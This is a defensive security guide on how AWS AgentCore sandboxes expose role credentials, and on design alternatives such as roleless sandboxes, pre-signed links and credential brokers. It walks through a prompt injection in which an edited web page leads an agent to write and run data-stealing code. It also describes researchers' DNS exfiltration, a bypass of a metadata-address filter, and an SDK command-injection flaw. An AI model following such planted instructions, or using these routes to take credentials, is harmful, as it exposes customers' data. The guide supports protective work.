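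A privileged agent doesn't share its instance, but it can stop or alter the AgentCore components that collect logs from the machine. The record of its actions might therefore be incomplete when an investigator needs it. AgentCore can still shut the instance down.

Instances also allow much longer sessions, up to fourteen days according to InfoQ (2026), compared with eight hours by default for a single microVM. This helps with long jobs but gives injected code more time to keep collecting fresh credentials. However, the instances are in the customer's own account, so the customer can inspect them and record their network traffic. They may suit a company with one trusted agent and a good security team. MicroVMs are safer for agents that must be protected from one another.

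### Is the exposure a vulnerability?

Sonrai Security reported to AWS that code in a Code Interpreter could read the role's credentials. AWS replied that this was expected behaviour and that customers are responsible for setting up roles properly under its shared responsibility model, which divides security duties between AWS and its customers. Researchers separately object that AWS's description of the service would lead customers to expect more protection.

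#### The credentials

AWS has a good case for letting code in the sandbox read the role's credentials. It promises that code can't get out of the microVM, and reading the credentials doesn't break that promise. AWS also can't tell the spreadsheet company's customers apart, so it couldn't set the right permissions for them. An AWS customer that doesn't want credentials in a Code Interpreter can create one without a role. Unit 42 agrees that reading the credentials there isn't a vulnerability in itself, because the service exists to run arbitrary code. Unit 42 takes a different view of Runtime, where an outsider might have been able to obtain the credentials through an ordinary web flaw such as SSRF.

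But AWS's conduct weakens its case somewhat. It published its page on credentials after Sonrai Security's report, so earlier customers had less warning. Sonrai also found that Code Interpreter rejected code containing the metadata address in plain form. The filter was easy to get around, but AWS probably would not have installed it if it had been content for any code to read the credentials.

Customers are responsible for the roles they use, but AWS's tools also made it easy to choose one with too many permissions. According to BeyondTrust, the default role AWS wrote for its starter toolkit could read every S3 bucket in the account and had full access to the account's stored secrets.

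Two versions of AWS's security guidance for Runtime describe customers' responsibility differently. Both make customers responsible for the commands that run in their sessions, but only one also states that customers are responsible for the security of any code executed in their container.

#### "Complete isolation"

The researchers have a stronger case against AWS's original description of Code Interpreter's Sandbox mode, which Sonrai quotes as offering "complete isolation with no external network access". This claim was about the network and didn't imply that the code had no credentials, but it was wrong. Code in Sandbox mode could reach S3 and look up internet addresses through the domain name system (DNS). BeyondTrust and Unit 42 each showed that these lookups could carry data out.

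BeyondTrust reported the problem on 1 September 2025. AWS reproduced it, released a fix in November and then withdrew the fix. In December AWS decided instead to change the documentation, which now describes the mode as having "limited external network access". AWS said publicly that its services were "operating as expected", though it had rated the problem's severity 7.5 out of 10. BeyondTrust published its findings in March 2026, and AWS blocked the channel in April.

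AWS's statement that a service is operating as expected therefore doesn't show that the behaviour is harmless, or that AWS can't change it. AWS had given customers a specific assurance about the network. Its documentation showed that code in Sandbox mode could use S3, as Sonrai points out, so a careful reader could have seen that the assurance wasn't literally true. But AWS didn't document the DNS lookups until researchers had reported them. Jason Soroko of Sectigo, which sells digital certificates, gave a similar warning about the mode's name in Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Flaw in AWS Bedrock Code Interpreter Raises Alarms*.

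Unit 42 goes further and says that customers who trust the word "sandbox" often attach powerful roles that they would never give to a Code Interpreter with internet access. That is plausible, but Unit 42 gives no figures on how often this happens, and its parent company sells products that find agents with excessive permissions. AWS's claim that separate microVMs prevent one user's agent from accessing another user's data is better evidence that its wording can mislead. The spreadsheet company could believe that claim, follow AWS's sample policy and still let A's session read B's files. B has no contract with AWS for this service, so it would complain to the spreadsheet company.

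## How untrusted code gets into the sandbox

To use a role's credentials, an attacker usually has to get code into a microVM that has them. An employee of the spreadsheet company may need only an ordinary cloud permission to do this. A user of its website has to go through the agent, and an outsider without an account has to plant text or software that the agent will pick up.

### Permission to run code in an existing sandbox

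A Code Interpreter is a separate resource in the customer's account and doesn't belong to any one agent. An agent uses it by sending it a program, but anyone else with the right permissions can do the same. In 2025, Sonrai Security's *AWS AgentCore* showed that such a person can act with the interpreter's role.

The attacker needs an identity in the company's cloud account with permissions to start a session and to submit code. Sonrai Security's code had no credentials to use in AWS's ready-made interpreter, but a custom interpreter gave it whatever role the customer had attached. For its second report, Sonrai started with an identity that wasn't allowed to list the account's EC2 instances, copied the credentials out of a custom interpreter, and used them to list the instances.

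Permission to submit code gives an employee the same access as assuming the role would. Sonrai Security called this "effectively an unlogged (by default) role assumption". A reviewer could easily miss it because the role's trust policy names only the AgentCore service, so it appears that no employee can assume the role.

AWS leaves customers to decide who may invoke an interpreter, but Sonrai objected that AWS had made this hard to control. Many AWS resources can have a resource policy, which lists who may use them, but in 2025 nothing in AgentCore could. Sonrai's substitute was a rule that blocks everyone except one agent's role from invoking a particular interpreter. Only administrators of a company's whole AWS organisation can set such a rule, so the developer who creates the interpreter usually can't. AWS's *Resource-based policies for Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* now lists support for Runtime,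 Gateway (which connects agents to tools) and Memory (which stores conversations). Code Interpreter, the component Sonrai was writing about, isn't on the list, so the objection still applies to it.

#### Commands and shells on Runtime and Harness

AWS added a similar route to Runtime on 17 March 2026. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Runtime now supports shell command execution* (2026) describes it as a way to run tests, install software and do other fixed tasks without using a model. It requires the `InvokeAgentRuntimeCommand` permission.

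Permission to run commands on an agent let the spreadsheet company's analyst read the role's credentials. BeyondTrust found that this permission was enough on both Runtime and Harness, although for a harness AWS also lists permission to invoke the underlying runtime. The discrepancy makes little difference to a reviewer, because people who may run commands on an agent can usually invoke it as well. Such commands also bypass the customer's guardrails, which filter the model's input and output.

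The attacker also needs the sandbox's identifier, which they can find if they have permission to list the account's agents or read its logs. BeyondTrust's method works only on runtimes that accept AWS identities, because runtimes that require a signed token from a login system reject the call.

A newer feature may weaken that last obstacle. AWS's *Interactive Shells (Terminals)* describes how to open a persistent command line inside a session, using a separate permission, `InvokeAgentRuntimeCommandShell`. One of its examples opens the shell with a login token, but AWS's security guidance for Runtime says that callers authenticate with AWS credentials. If the example is right, an ordinary user's token might open a shell on some runtimes, so a company that relies on login tokens should try this with a test account. BeyondTrust's sample rule for blocking commands across an organisation covers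 only the older permission, so it would leave shells available.

AWS advises customers to give these permissions only to people who need them, but customers can lose track of who has them. According to AWS's *Execute shell commands in AgentCore Runtime sessions*, agents deployed before 17 March 2026 support commands only after the customer redeploys them. The same is true of shells for agents deployed before 5 June. A routine update can therefore enable commands or shells on an agent that did not support them when somebody last reviewed it.

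### Permission to create a sandbox and attach a role

An attacker who runs code in an existing sandbox gets only the role that sandbox already has. Creating a new sandbox lets the attacker choose the role but requires more permissions. The most important is `iam:PassRole`, which allows a person to assign a role to an AWS service. BeyondTrust mapped both methods for all four components.

| Component | Permissions to use an existing sandbox | Further permissions to create one with a chosen role |
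|---|---|---|
| Runtime | Run commands | Pass the role; create a runtime, its endpoint and its workload identity |
| Harness | Run commands (AWS adds: invoke the runtime) | Pass the role; create a harness and the runtime beneath it; read the runtime's details |
| Code Interpreter | Start a session; submit code | Pass the role; create an interpreter |
| Browser | Start a session; connect to its automation stream | Pass the role; create a browser |

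Suppose a developer at the spreadsheet company is allowed to create code interpreters and pass roles, but not to open the billing database. The developer finds a role that can read the database and that AgentCore can assume, creates an interpreter with that role, and submits a program to it. Securing the company's production agents wouldn't prevent this, because they aren't involved. BeyondTrust says most accidental cases come from companies granting `iam:PassRole` more widely than their deployments require.

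AWS's ready-made policy for AgentCore administrators, *BedrockAgentCoreFullAccess*, combines all these powers. It allows every AgentCore action and lets its holder pass roles with "BedrockAgentCore" in their names. The default roles that AWS's web console creates for Runtime and Harness have such names, and according to BeyondTrust, customers often add permissions to them. Someone with this policy could therefore attach a production agent's role to a new sandbox. A trust policy that accepts requests from only one named AgentCore resource should prevent this, because the new sandbox would have a different name.

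A wildcard permission such as "every AgentCore action" also covers actions that AWS adds later, so an administrator who granted it in 2025 gave permission to run commands and open shells before either function existed.

### Callers who can only send requests to the agent

Users of the spreadsheet company's website have no identity in its cloud account. What they can do depends on how much of their input the company's server passes to AgentCore.

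Besides a message, a request to a harness can name skills, which are bundles of instructions and scripts that the harness fetches from S3 or a Git repository and gives to the agent. AWS says the harness treats all skill content as trusted and doesn't inspect it. If the company's server forwards requests unchanged, a user can bring scripts into the session by naming their own skills. Callers who control the model settings can also redirect the harness's signed requests to a server they choose, without running any code.

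A user can also try to bypass the model's judgement. Normally the model decides when to use a tool and produces a structured request for it, but a user might put a ready-made request in the input, hoping that the agent program will carry it out. Harness refuses such requests when they arrive in the final message. Runtime has no equivalent check, so the customer's own program has to remove them.

AWS makes customers responsible for validating all this input and says that anyone who passes the login check has "access to the full microVM session", including its tools. That is reasonable when the callers are the customer's own programs, but a web page that only forwards requests to a harness offers little protection. The spreadsheet company's server should build each request itself and copy only the user's text into it.

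### Package names that ran as commands

Helper code can turn harmless-looking input into a command. AWS's Python software development kit (SDK) for building AgentCore agents has a function, `install_packages()`, that adds Python packages to a Code Interpreter session. It checks each package name, inserts it into an installation command and sends the command to the interpreter. Sergio Garcia of BeyondTrust found that a crafted name could pass the check and run as a separate command.

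*A Package Name Was All It Took* (Smith, 2026) describes two checks on package names that failed. The first rejected names containing any of five characters, but the list was incomplete. In April 2026, AWS replaced it with a check that accepted only names in the expected format. The new check was too permissive about the part of a name that requests a package's optional features, and Garcia put a command there. In July, AWS made the SDK quote each name so that the interpreter would treat it as plain text. This fixed the underlying mistake, whereas the earlier checks had tried to anticipate every dangerous name.

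The flaws have separate entries in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities. CVE-2026-12530 affects versions 1.1.3 to 1.6.0 of the SDK, and version 1.6.1 fixes it. Version 1.18.1 fixes CVE-2026-16796, which AWS lists as affecting all earlier versions. Mascellino (2026), in *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Flaws Could Expose AWS Credentials*, reports that an attacker could obtain credentials only if three conditions held:

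- input that the attacker could influence reached `install_packages()`;
- the application used a vulnerable version of the SDK;
- the Code Interpreter was a custom one with an execution role.

BeyondTrust said Firecracker's isolation held throughout. The attacker's commands ran inside the microVM meant to run the installation and read the credentials from there.

AWS gave both flaws 7.3 out of 10 under version 3.1 of the standard severity scale and 8.4 under version 4.0. The detailed ratings in Tenable's *CVE-2026-12530* (2026) assume that the attacker has a low level of access and that some user action is involved. They also assume no harm to systems other than the vulnerable one, so the scores leave out whatever an attacker could do elsewhere with stolen credentials. The risk is lower than the scores suggest for an interpreter without a role and higher for one that can read 400,000 customer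 files.

The flaws give little extra to an attacker who can already get the agent to write and run any program. They matter most in an application that tightly controls which code it runs but lets users or documents choose the packages. For example, the spreadsheet company might run only programs its own developers wrote but install any package listed in a customer's project file. Garcia told Smith, "We just needed a package name the validation would accept."

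Customers have to install the fixes themselves because the SDK is part of their own applications. The first fix came out in April, but AWS didn't announce the flaw until 17 June, in *CVE-2026-12530* (2026). That bulletin said the worst danger was that a crafted name could redirect the installation to someone else's package server. For customers who can't upgrade, AWS's *CVE-2026-16796* (2026) advises against passing untrusted or model-generated names to the function. This is sensible even after upgrading, because a correctly quoted name can still refer to a malicious package.

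### Documents and web pages

An attacker who can't send the agent anything directly may still be able to write something it will read. For example, a user might ask the spreadsheet agent to compare their sales with industry figures on a web page that an attacker has edited.

1. The agent fetches the page and adds its text to the model's input, along with the user's question and the company's instructions.
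2. Part of the text says that the figures need a correction before use and describes a program to make it. The program would also send data to the attacker.
3. The model takes this as part of the job and writes the program.
4. The agent passes the program to its code tool, which runs it with the role's credentials within reach.

The attack works only if the agent reads the page, the model follows the planted instructions and nothing stops the program before it runs. Models don't always follow such instructions, but an attacker can plant them in many places and wait. A scan of the page for malicious software may find nothing, because the model writes the code and the page doesn't have to contain any. The program may not look suspicious either. BeyondTrust warns that a prompt can lead a model to write data analysis code in which the theft looks like a legitimate step.

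An attacker can sometimes get code into the sandbox without misleading the model. AWS suggests that coding agents use its shells to copy a project from a repository, install the packages it requires and run its tests. Each of those steps can run code that the project's author wrote. If the author is hostile, even a model that resists prompt injection perfectly will run the hostile code when a user asks it to run the tests.

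Harness doesn't screen prompts. Customers can put AgentCore Gateway in front of a runtime to apply guardrails, but AWS warns that callers who can reach the runtime directly bypass them. A filter at the gateway would also check only what passes through it, such as the user's question, and not a web page that the agent fetches later. The AgentCorruption demonstration needed only one chat message, so an attacker who can chat with a public agent doesn't need to plant a web page.

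### Compromised packages

An attacker who takes over a popular package needs no contact with the agent, its users or its operator. On 17 November 2026, somebody published two malicious versions of Microsoft Agent Framework, a library for building AI agents, on PyPI, the public index of Python packages. *Microsoft agent-framework Compromised* (Read, 2026), an analysis for the cloud security company Wiz, reports that version 1.26.1 appeared at 20:35 UTC and version 1.26.2 at about 21:08, and that both were gone by about 21:30.

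Installing either version added a file that Python runs every time it starts, so the malicious program ran even if the application never used Agent Framework. In a sandbox where an agent and its code tool share one Python installation, running any Python program the model wrote would also have started the malicious program.

The program searched environment variables, including those of up to 300 other processes, and dozens of files that often hold credentials. It also requested tokens for 12 kinds of resource from Azure's metadata service, among them file storage and stored secrets. The second version also targeted tokens from GitHub Actions, a service that builds and tests software automatically. As Read describes it, the program didn't request AWS credentials from a metadata endpoint, so it would probably have missed an AgentCore role's credentials. It did look for AWS keys in environment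 variables, and a thief could easily add the missing request.

*agent-framework compromised*, by the software security company Endor Labs, reports that the company's systems detected each version within three minutes of publication. The package normally gets about 41,000 downloads a week, or roughly 240 an hour, though not all of those are of the latest version. The thieves sent the stolen data to a free web service, and Read confirmed that the service captured at most 50 requests, but even one request could contain working credentials for several systems.

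How the attacker got in is still unclear. Microsoft's public code repository has no matching release and its main branch doesn't contain the malicious code, which suggests that someone uploaded the package directly to the index. Microsoft had not explained the incident by 22 November, according to KBY Technologies' *Microsoft agent-framework PyPI Package Hijacked*.

Operators who had pinned their applications to an exact earlier version would not have installed the malicious versions. Pinning is harder with a Code Interpreter, which comes with packages that AWS has chosen, so customers depend on those packages even if they never install any themselves. BeyondTrust counted more than 270 third-party packages and noted that a compromised one could let an attacker take control as soon as a program loaded it.

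### Questions for listing who can place code in a sandbox

An assessor can work through these questions for each sandbox and write down names. An answer of "nobody outside the team" is useful only after somebody has checked the policies.

1. Which people and programs may submit code to it, run commands in it, open a shell or control its browser? Check both `InvokeAgentRuntimeCommand` and `InvokeAgentRuntimeCommandShell`.
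2. Who holds a wildcard permission for AgentCore? Include everyone with `BedrockAgentCoreFullAccess`, and anyone who can grant themselves new permissions.
3. Who can create sandboxes and attach roles to them? Start with the roles whose trust policies accept AgentCore, then find everyone who may pass each one.
4. Who can change what an existing sandbox runs? This includes people who can update the agent, replace its container image or edit the repositories that hold its skills.
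5. What can a user control besides the text of a message? Look for skills, model settings, tool requests and package names that the company's server forwards.
6. Which documents, websites and messages does the agent read, and who can write to them? For the spreadsheet company the answer includes all 400 customers and anyone who sends those customers a file.
7. Does the agent ever run other people's projects, tests or installation files? If so, their authors belong on the list.
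8. Which packages can enter without review? Record the version of the AgentCore SDK, whether builds accept new releases automatically and who supplies the packages already in the sandbox.

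## Deciding whether the sandbox needs credentials at all

If a sandbox has no role attached, its metadata endpoint can't return role credentials, no matter whose code runs inside. Operators should therefore consider leaving out the role before any other measure. Tighter permissions and shorter credential lifetimes only limit what an attacker can do with credentials that are still available.

On AgentCore, Code Interpreter and Browser can run without a role. If the spreadsheet company sends the model's programs to a Code Interpreter that has no role, the agent's own role on Runtime still needs permission to call the language model and use the interpreter. The agent's role doesn't need permission to open the bucket if other software fetches the files.

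### A decision procedure

An operator can list what the programs in each sandbox read and write, and then work through these questions.

1. Does the program have to call a cloud service itself? A program that adds up columns needs a file, but it makes no difference to the program how the file got there. Such a sandbox needs no role, because other software can pass files in and take results out.
2. Can trusted software tell which files the program needs before it starts? If so, copy them in. If they are too large to copy every time, give the program links that each open one file for a limited time.
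3. Does the agent need to look things up as it works, in ways a developer can foresee? Write a fixed function for each kind of lookup and run it outside the sandbox.
4. Does the program need to use a service more freely, as a coding agent uses GitHub? Use a credential broker, a service outside the sandbox that holds the key and makes or signs approved requests.
5. Attach a role if none of these will work. An agent that repairs a company's cloud servers, for example, may need dozens of different actions in an order nobody can predict.

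Under the first four answers, trusted software also has to identify which customer the session is for. The spreadsheet company's server gets this from the user's login. If the server instead accepted a customer number from the model, malicious text in a spreadsheet cell could change that number.

Leaving out the role doesn't remove keys stored in environment variables or files, so the operator has to look for those separately.

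### Copying the files in

Suppose a user at customer A asks for total sales in June.

1. The company's server identifies A from the login and finds A's June file in the bucket.
2. The server reads the file with its own role and puts a copy in a new Code Interpreter session that has no role.
3. The model writes a program, and the interpreter runs it on the copy.
4. The server collects the result and saves it among A's files, under a name the server has chosen.

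If the file contains an attacker's instructions, the program can still falsify the total or ruin the copy. It can also try to send the June file out through any network access the sandbox has. But it can't open B's files or overwrite A's original, because it has no credentials that would let it do either in S3.

The server has to choose the name in step 4 because the program may be hostile. If the program chose the name, it could pick the name of one of B's files. The server's role covers the whole bucket, so the server would overwrite that file and become a confused deputy.

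The order of the steps matters too. *Sandbox firewall*, a guide from Vercel, a web hosting company that also sells sandboxes, suggests fetching the data first, then closing off the network and starting the untrusted program. That order wouldn't be enough in an AgentCore sandbox with a role, because the metadata endpoint would still supply credentials after setup.

Copying is awkward when nobody knows in advance which files the program will need. If a user asks when sales began to fall, the program may need several years of monthly files. The company could copy in all 1,000 of A's files, which would expose them to hostile code but keep the other 399,000 out of reach. Or the agent could request files one at a time from the server, which would refuse any that weren't A's.

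A sandbox from another company may start without an AWS role. For example, OpenAI can create a container for a request and let a model run commands in it. The container isn't part of the customer's AWS account, so it presumably has no AWS role unless the customer passes credentials in.

### Links that open one file

S3 can also give access to a single file through a pre-signed URL, a web link containing a request that someone with the right permissions has already signed. The signature covers the action, file name and expiry time, so changing any of them invalidates the link.

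For the June analysis, the company's server could create two links, each valid for ten minutes. The program would use one to read A's June file and the other to upload a result to one new location, without any credentials of its own. The links should work even in Code Interpreter's Sandbox mode, since code there can reach S3.

The links are bearer credentials, so hostile code can pass them to an outsider, who can download the June file until the ten minutes are up. The outsider can also use the upload link to replace the result with a false one. An attacker could do much more damage with the role's credentials.

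The server must still check that every requested file belongs to the logged-in customer before it signs a link. Without that check, a misled model can request B's file, and the server will sign the link with its own authority. The server should also send links straight to the sandbox where possible, because a link that passes through the model may end up in a log or in the agent's answer.

If the server signs a link with temporary credentials, the link stops working when those credentials expire, even if its own expiry time is later. A long analysis may therefore need new links partway through.

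### A gateway to fixed functions

For agents that need answers rather than files, Sonrai Security recommends writing the operation in advance as a function on Lambda, an AWS service that runs short programs on request. The agent calls the function through AgentCore Gateway and supplies only the parameters. Sonrai says this suits agents that use AWS in a repeatable or predictable way.

The spreadsheet company might write a function that returns one month's sales.

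1. The model asks for the sales tool and gives the month as June.
2. The gateway checks that this caller may use the tool and passes the request on.
3. The function checks that the month is valid, gets the customer's identity from the verified login, and reads the file with its own role.
4. The function returns the figures, which the agent can pass to a program in a sandbox without a role.

Hostile text can still make the model request every month of tenant A's records, or call the function thousands of times and run up a bill. It can't make the function delete a file or read tenant B's files, because the function contains no code to do either.

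This protection depends on how narrow the function is. Sonrai's advice limits which operations an agent can perform, but the company must also limit whose data those operations return. If the customer number is a parameter, the model can supply B's number and retrieve B's sales. A function that accepts any file name or database query has much the same weakness as a role that can read everything.

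According to AWS, a gateway's policies can control which callers may use which targets and under what conditions, and customers can add their own code to inspect or change requests and responses. These controls don't help if the sandbox has a role that can open the bucket, because hostile code can then bypass the sales function and open the bucket directly.

Sonrai also suggests enforcing the design by blocking everyone in the organisation from creating a Code Interpreter. That would work for a company whose agents only look things up. The spreadsheet company needs to run programs that nobody has written yet, so it would do better to block only interpreters that have roles, if its rules allow that distinction.

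### A broker that adds the key

A fixed function can't easily replace a whole outside service. A coding agent may use GitHub in hundreds of ways, and its tools are built to send GitHub a key. A credential broker lets those tools work while keeping the key outside the sandbox.

Docker Sandboxes, which runs coding agents in microVMs on a developer's computer, has a broker of this kind. Docker's *Manage credentials* describes how it works.

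1. The developer stores the real key on the host, usually in the operating system's password store.
2. A program in the sandbox sends GitHub a request with a placeholder where the key should be.
3. A proxy on the host intercepts the request and checks whether its destination is one that should receive the key.
4. If so, the proxy replaces the placeholder with the key and forwards the request.

HTTPS encryption normally stops a proxy from reading or changing the request. Cloudflare's *Dynamic, identity-aware, and secure Sandbox auth* (2026) describes a system that solves this by creating a certificate authority for each sandbox and making the sandbox trust it. The proxy can then impersonate the destination, decrypt the request, add the key and re-encrypt the request for the real service.

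A broker for S3 has more to do, because AWS requests carry a signature instead of the key. It would have to sign each request or fetch the file itself. Cloudflare shows the second approach with its own storage service. When a program requests a file by name, the proxy adds the sandbox's identifier to the front of the name before fetching the file, so the program can reach only files stored under that identifier.

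The spreadsheet company could do the same with customer numbers if its server recorded which session belonged to which customer. A program in A's session would request the June file and always get A's. It couldn't request B's, because it would have no way to name a file outside A's part of the bucket.

#### Anthropic's reason for moving the keys

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, changed its own hosted agent service in this way. Its *Scaling Managed Agents* says that the first design ran the agent program and the code Claude wrote in the same container as the credentials. A prompt injection only had to get Claude to read its own environment. An attacker who obtained the tokens stored there could start new sessions without the original restrictions.

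Anthropic considered giving the tokens fewer permissions but objected that this "encodes an assumption about what Claude can't do with a limited token", which becomes less safe as models improve. It instead moved the tokens out of the code's reach. When Claude uses an outside tool, a proxy receives a token that identifies the session, fetches the matching credentials from a vault and calls the tool. The program that runs the agent never receives those credentials either.

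The argument is a good reason to keep keys out of sandboxes, but it also applies to the broker's rules. Whoever decides which requests to allow is making an assumption about what a capable model could do with those requests.

Anthropic handles Git differently. While setting up the sandbox, it uses a repository's access token to clone the code, then builds the token into the clone's remote connection. Anthropic says the agent can then push changes without handling the token. Engineers who adopt this design should check where the token ends up, because Git often keeps connection details in an ordinary file that any program in the sandbox could read.

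#### Vaults that hand the key over

AWS recommends AgentCore Identity for access to outside services such as Slack and GitHub. It stores API keys and OAuth credentials, which let a program act for a user without the user's password. AWS says this keeps the keys and credentials out of the agent's code and logs. But AWS also describes agents retrieving OAuth tokens on behalf of users, and a retrieved token is inside the agent's microVM, where other code may be able to read it.

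Used this way, Identity stores the token and then passes it into the sandbox. This is still much better than typing a key into the agent's settings, especially if the token is for one user and expires soon. A company that wants to keep the token out of the sandbox altogether needs a component outside the sandbox to make the request.

### Theft and misuse

LangChain, which makes tools for building agents, writes in *How Auth Proxy secures network access for LangSmith agent sandboxes* that an agent needs "the effect of the credential" but not the credential itself. Hostile code in the same sandbox can't steal the key, but it gets the same effect, because it can send any request the broker permits for as long as the session lasts.

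With Docker, for example, the private SSH key that a developer uses to log in to other machines and sign work stays on the host. Programs in the sandbox can ask for signatures but can't read or copy the key. A hostile program could still use a signature to change any repository that the developer's key can change, if the network rules allow the connection.

Suppose the spreadsheet company builds a broker that signs every S3 request with the role from AWS's sample policy. Code in A's session can no longer steal credentials. But it can still ask for B's June file, and the broker will sign the request, so all the files are as exposed to that code as they were before.

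If the broker instead limits each session to its own customer, hostile code in A's session can reach only A's 1,000 files. It may still read or overwrite all of them, so the company should also ask whether an analysis needs to write to existing files. After the session ends, the attacker keeps any data already copied out but has no credential to get more.

Some brokers can set quite narrow limits on how a key is used. Tuttle (2026), in *A sandbox without a network boundary is only half a sandbox*, says that Vercel's firewall can add a key only to requests with a particular path or method. A program might then be able to submit results to a service but not read from it. Tuttle describes a sample policy as adding a key "only for one operation", but the code specifies only the service's address, with no path or method, so it appears to add the key to every request sent there. A developer who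 copies it would give the sandbox more authority than the description suggests.

Vercel's firewall can also forward requests to a company's own proxy, with a signed token identifying the sandbox that sent them. The spreadsheet company could use the token to look up which of its customers the sandbox is serving and reject requests for anyone else's files. In a guide to running Claude's tools in its sandboxes, Vercel says it adds a key only to requests belonging to the current session.

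An operator also has to watch for permitted requests that return new credentials. If a service lets users create keys and the broker allows requests to do so, hostile code can get a real key in the reply and take it elsewhere.

### How brokers fail

Every time a program makes a request, a broker has to decide correctly where each key may go. Docker Sandboxes got this wrong for about eleven weeks in 2026.

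#### The Docker Sandboxes vulnerability

Docker lets other people publish "kits", which are packaged configurations for agents. A kit lists the services it needs keys for and the addresses that should receive those keys. From version 0.43.0, released on 15 September 2026, Docker Sandboxes asked the developer to approve these addresses and saved the answer.

Peyton Kennedy of Endor Labs found that the software never read the saved addresses again. The Hacker News' *Docker Sandboxes Flaw Lets Malicious AI Agent Kit Updates Steal Developers' API* (2026) explains that the proxy checked only whether the developer had approved the service by name. It then sent the key to whatever addresses the current version of the kit listed. An attack needed three things to happen:

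- a developer approved a third-party kit's use of a key;
- the attacker controlled a later version of that kit, published in the same place;
- the developer started a sandbox with the new version.

In Kennedy's test, a developer had approved a kit that could send a key only to Anthropic. Kennedy replaced the kit with a version that listed a test server. Docker Sandboxes showed no new prompt, and the proxy sent the server a dummy key. The approval remained valid even after Kennedy deleted the original sandbox. A malicious kit could also add its own server to the list of addresses the sandbox could contact.

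The flaw, CVE-2026-136998, affected code shared by 13 built-in services, including Anthropic, OpenAI, GitHub and Google. Kennedy tested only the Anthropic service. Docker fixed the flaw in version 0.55.0 on 30 November, and by the next day nobody had reported an attack using it. Endor Labs' *CVE-2026-136998* notes that Docker had promised developers their keys would never enter the sandbox. The flaw did not break that promise, because the keys went directly from the host to the wrong server.

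Kennedy first rated the flaw 9.3 out of 10 on version 3.1 of the severity scale, then lowered the score to 8.2 because the attacker's kit is a file that the developer has to fetch. Under version 4.0, Kennedy's score is 6.9, while Intruder's *CVE-2026-136998* (2026) records Docker's as 5.6. Kennedy's score is higher because, unlike Docker's, it counts harm to the account that the stolen key opens. That harm is the main concern for a developer whose GitHub key can change the company's code, so Kennedy's score is the more useful guide for them.

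The log recorded the connection to the attacker's server as allowed but didn't mention that the proxy had added a key, so a developer who noticed the unfamiliar address couldn't tell whether a key had gone there. SC Media's *Docker sandboxes vulnerability exposes developer API keys* (2026) passes on advice to upgrade, review earlier approvals and replace keys after any suspicious activity. Since the log wouldn't show a leaked key, anyone who ran an updated third-party kit during those eleven weeks might reasonably replace the keys without waiting for signs of misuse.

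An earlier version of Docker's *Manage credentials* said that Docker Sandboxes would ask for approval again if a kit requested addresses the developer hadn't approved. But it also said that the existence of an approval was enough to authorise use of the key, which is how the software behaved. The current version says that the approved addresses control where the proxy can send a key, and that an entry with no addresses grants no access.

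#### Other ways for a key to get out

Docker had already fixed a related weakness on 3 November. According to Docker's release notes, until version 0.51.0 the proxy could fill in a developer's custom secret even if the developer hadn't listed a destination for it.

stack.watch's *Docker Sandboxes*, a list of published vulnerabilities, describes two more broker flaws from October. In CVE-2026-105570, the proxy was supposed to hide the tokens that a login service returned, but it treated capital and small letters in the service's address as different. Code in the sandbox could reach the real service under a different spelling and, if the user completed the login, receive the tokens.

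In CVE-2026-105452, code could add its own credential to a request alongside the one the proxy supplied. Some services might then treat the request as coming from the attacker's account, which would let the attacker see any of the developer's data in the request, though not the developer's key.

A service can also return a key by accident, for instance in an error message that repeats the request. Docker's proxy checks replies for custom secrets, in their original form and in several common encodings, and masks any it finds. Docker warns that this can't catch everything, because a service might split the secret between two fields or send it over a type of connection that the proxy doesn't inspect.

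Brokers also don't handle every kind of traffic. Cloudflare's *Outbound traffic* says its proxy intercepts only web requests on the two standard ports. Many databases use their own protocols, so this proxy can't add passwords to their connections. A developer may then be tempted to put the password in the sandbox, where the broker can't protect it.

### What the alternatives cost

Attaching a role takes one line of configuration, and every alternative takes more work. Copying files probably takes the least, since the company's server already handles uploads and logins. With a fixed function, a developer has to step in each time the agent needs to do something new. A broker needs rules for every service it covers, and somebody has to update them when a service changes.

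A broker can also break programs. Some don't trust the certificate authority that the proxy depends on, though Cloudflare tries to configure common programs automatically. Docker warns that masking a secret in a reply can make the reply unreadable to the program that requested it.

How much delay these designs add is less clear. Cloudflare runs its proxy on the same machine as the sandbox and calls the extra delay "extremely minimal", but gives no figure. Anthropic reports that its redesign cut the typical wait for the first piece of a response by roughly 60%, and the wait that only the slowest 5% of sessions exceed by more than 90%, because the model no longer has to wait for a container before it starts work. These figures don't measure the proxy's own delay, but they show that moving the agent program out of the sandbox needn't make an agent feel slower.

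Copying and links can be slow for large files. If the spreadsheet company copied all 1,000 of A's files into every session, users would wait for many files that no program opened.

The most serious drawback of a broker is that it gathers valuable keys in one place. Docker makes stored keys available to every sandbox on the computer unless the developer limits them, so one mistake in the broker can expose a key that many agents share. If the spreadsheet company's broker had access to the whole bucket, it would be an attacker's best target in the system.

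Putting the broker on the same machine as the sandbox also gives an attacker more to gain from an escape. Several of the 12 vulnerabilities that stack.watch lists for Docker Sandboxes in 2026 could give hostile code access to the host. The worst, rated 9.4, allowed code in a sandbox on a Mac to read and change files on the host, and possibly to run programs there. A program running under the developer's account on the host may be able to get keys from the password store. On Linux machines without such a store, Docker keeps the keys in a file that any process running under that account can read.

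A broker is usually worth having when the only alternative is to put the key in the sandbox. Code in the sandbox can read an exposed key without finding a flaw, whereas stealing one from a broker normally requires a mistake in the broker or an escape from the microVM. The company can reduce the damage from either failure by giving each broker only the keys it needs and limiting each key to one sandbox or customer.

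The spreadsheet company doesn't need a broker for its main job, because it can copy files into an interpreter that has no role and use links for files too big to copy. It might add a broker later if customers want the agent to fetch data from their own accounting services. The agent's microVM on Runtime will have a role either way, so the company still has to protect that microVM's metadata endpoint.

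## Protecting the metadata endpoint

The spreadsheet company can require version 2 of the metadata service in its agent's microVM. This prevents an outsider from getting the credentials through many common web flaws, but hostile code inside the microVM can still get them unless the company puts a separate barrier between that code and the endpoint.

### How version 2 works

Under version 1 of the Instance Metadata Service, a program gets credentials by sending a GET request, the type a browser sends to load a page. Version 2 adds a step before this request, and AWS's *Use the Instance Metadata Service to access instance metadata* describes how it works on EC2.

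1. The program sends the service a PUT request, a type that websites seldom use. A header, which is a labelled line of extra information, says how long the program wants a token to last, from one second to six hours.
2. The service returns a metadata session token.
3. The program sends a GET request for the credentials, with the token in another header.
4. The service checks the token and returns the credentials. If the machine requires version 2 and the token is missing, invalid or expired, the service returns an error instead.

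The program can reuse the token until it expires and then request another. A token works only on the instance where the program obtained it. The cloud credentials expire separately from the token.

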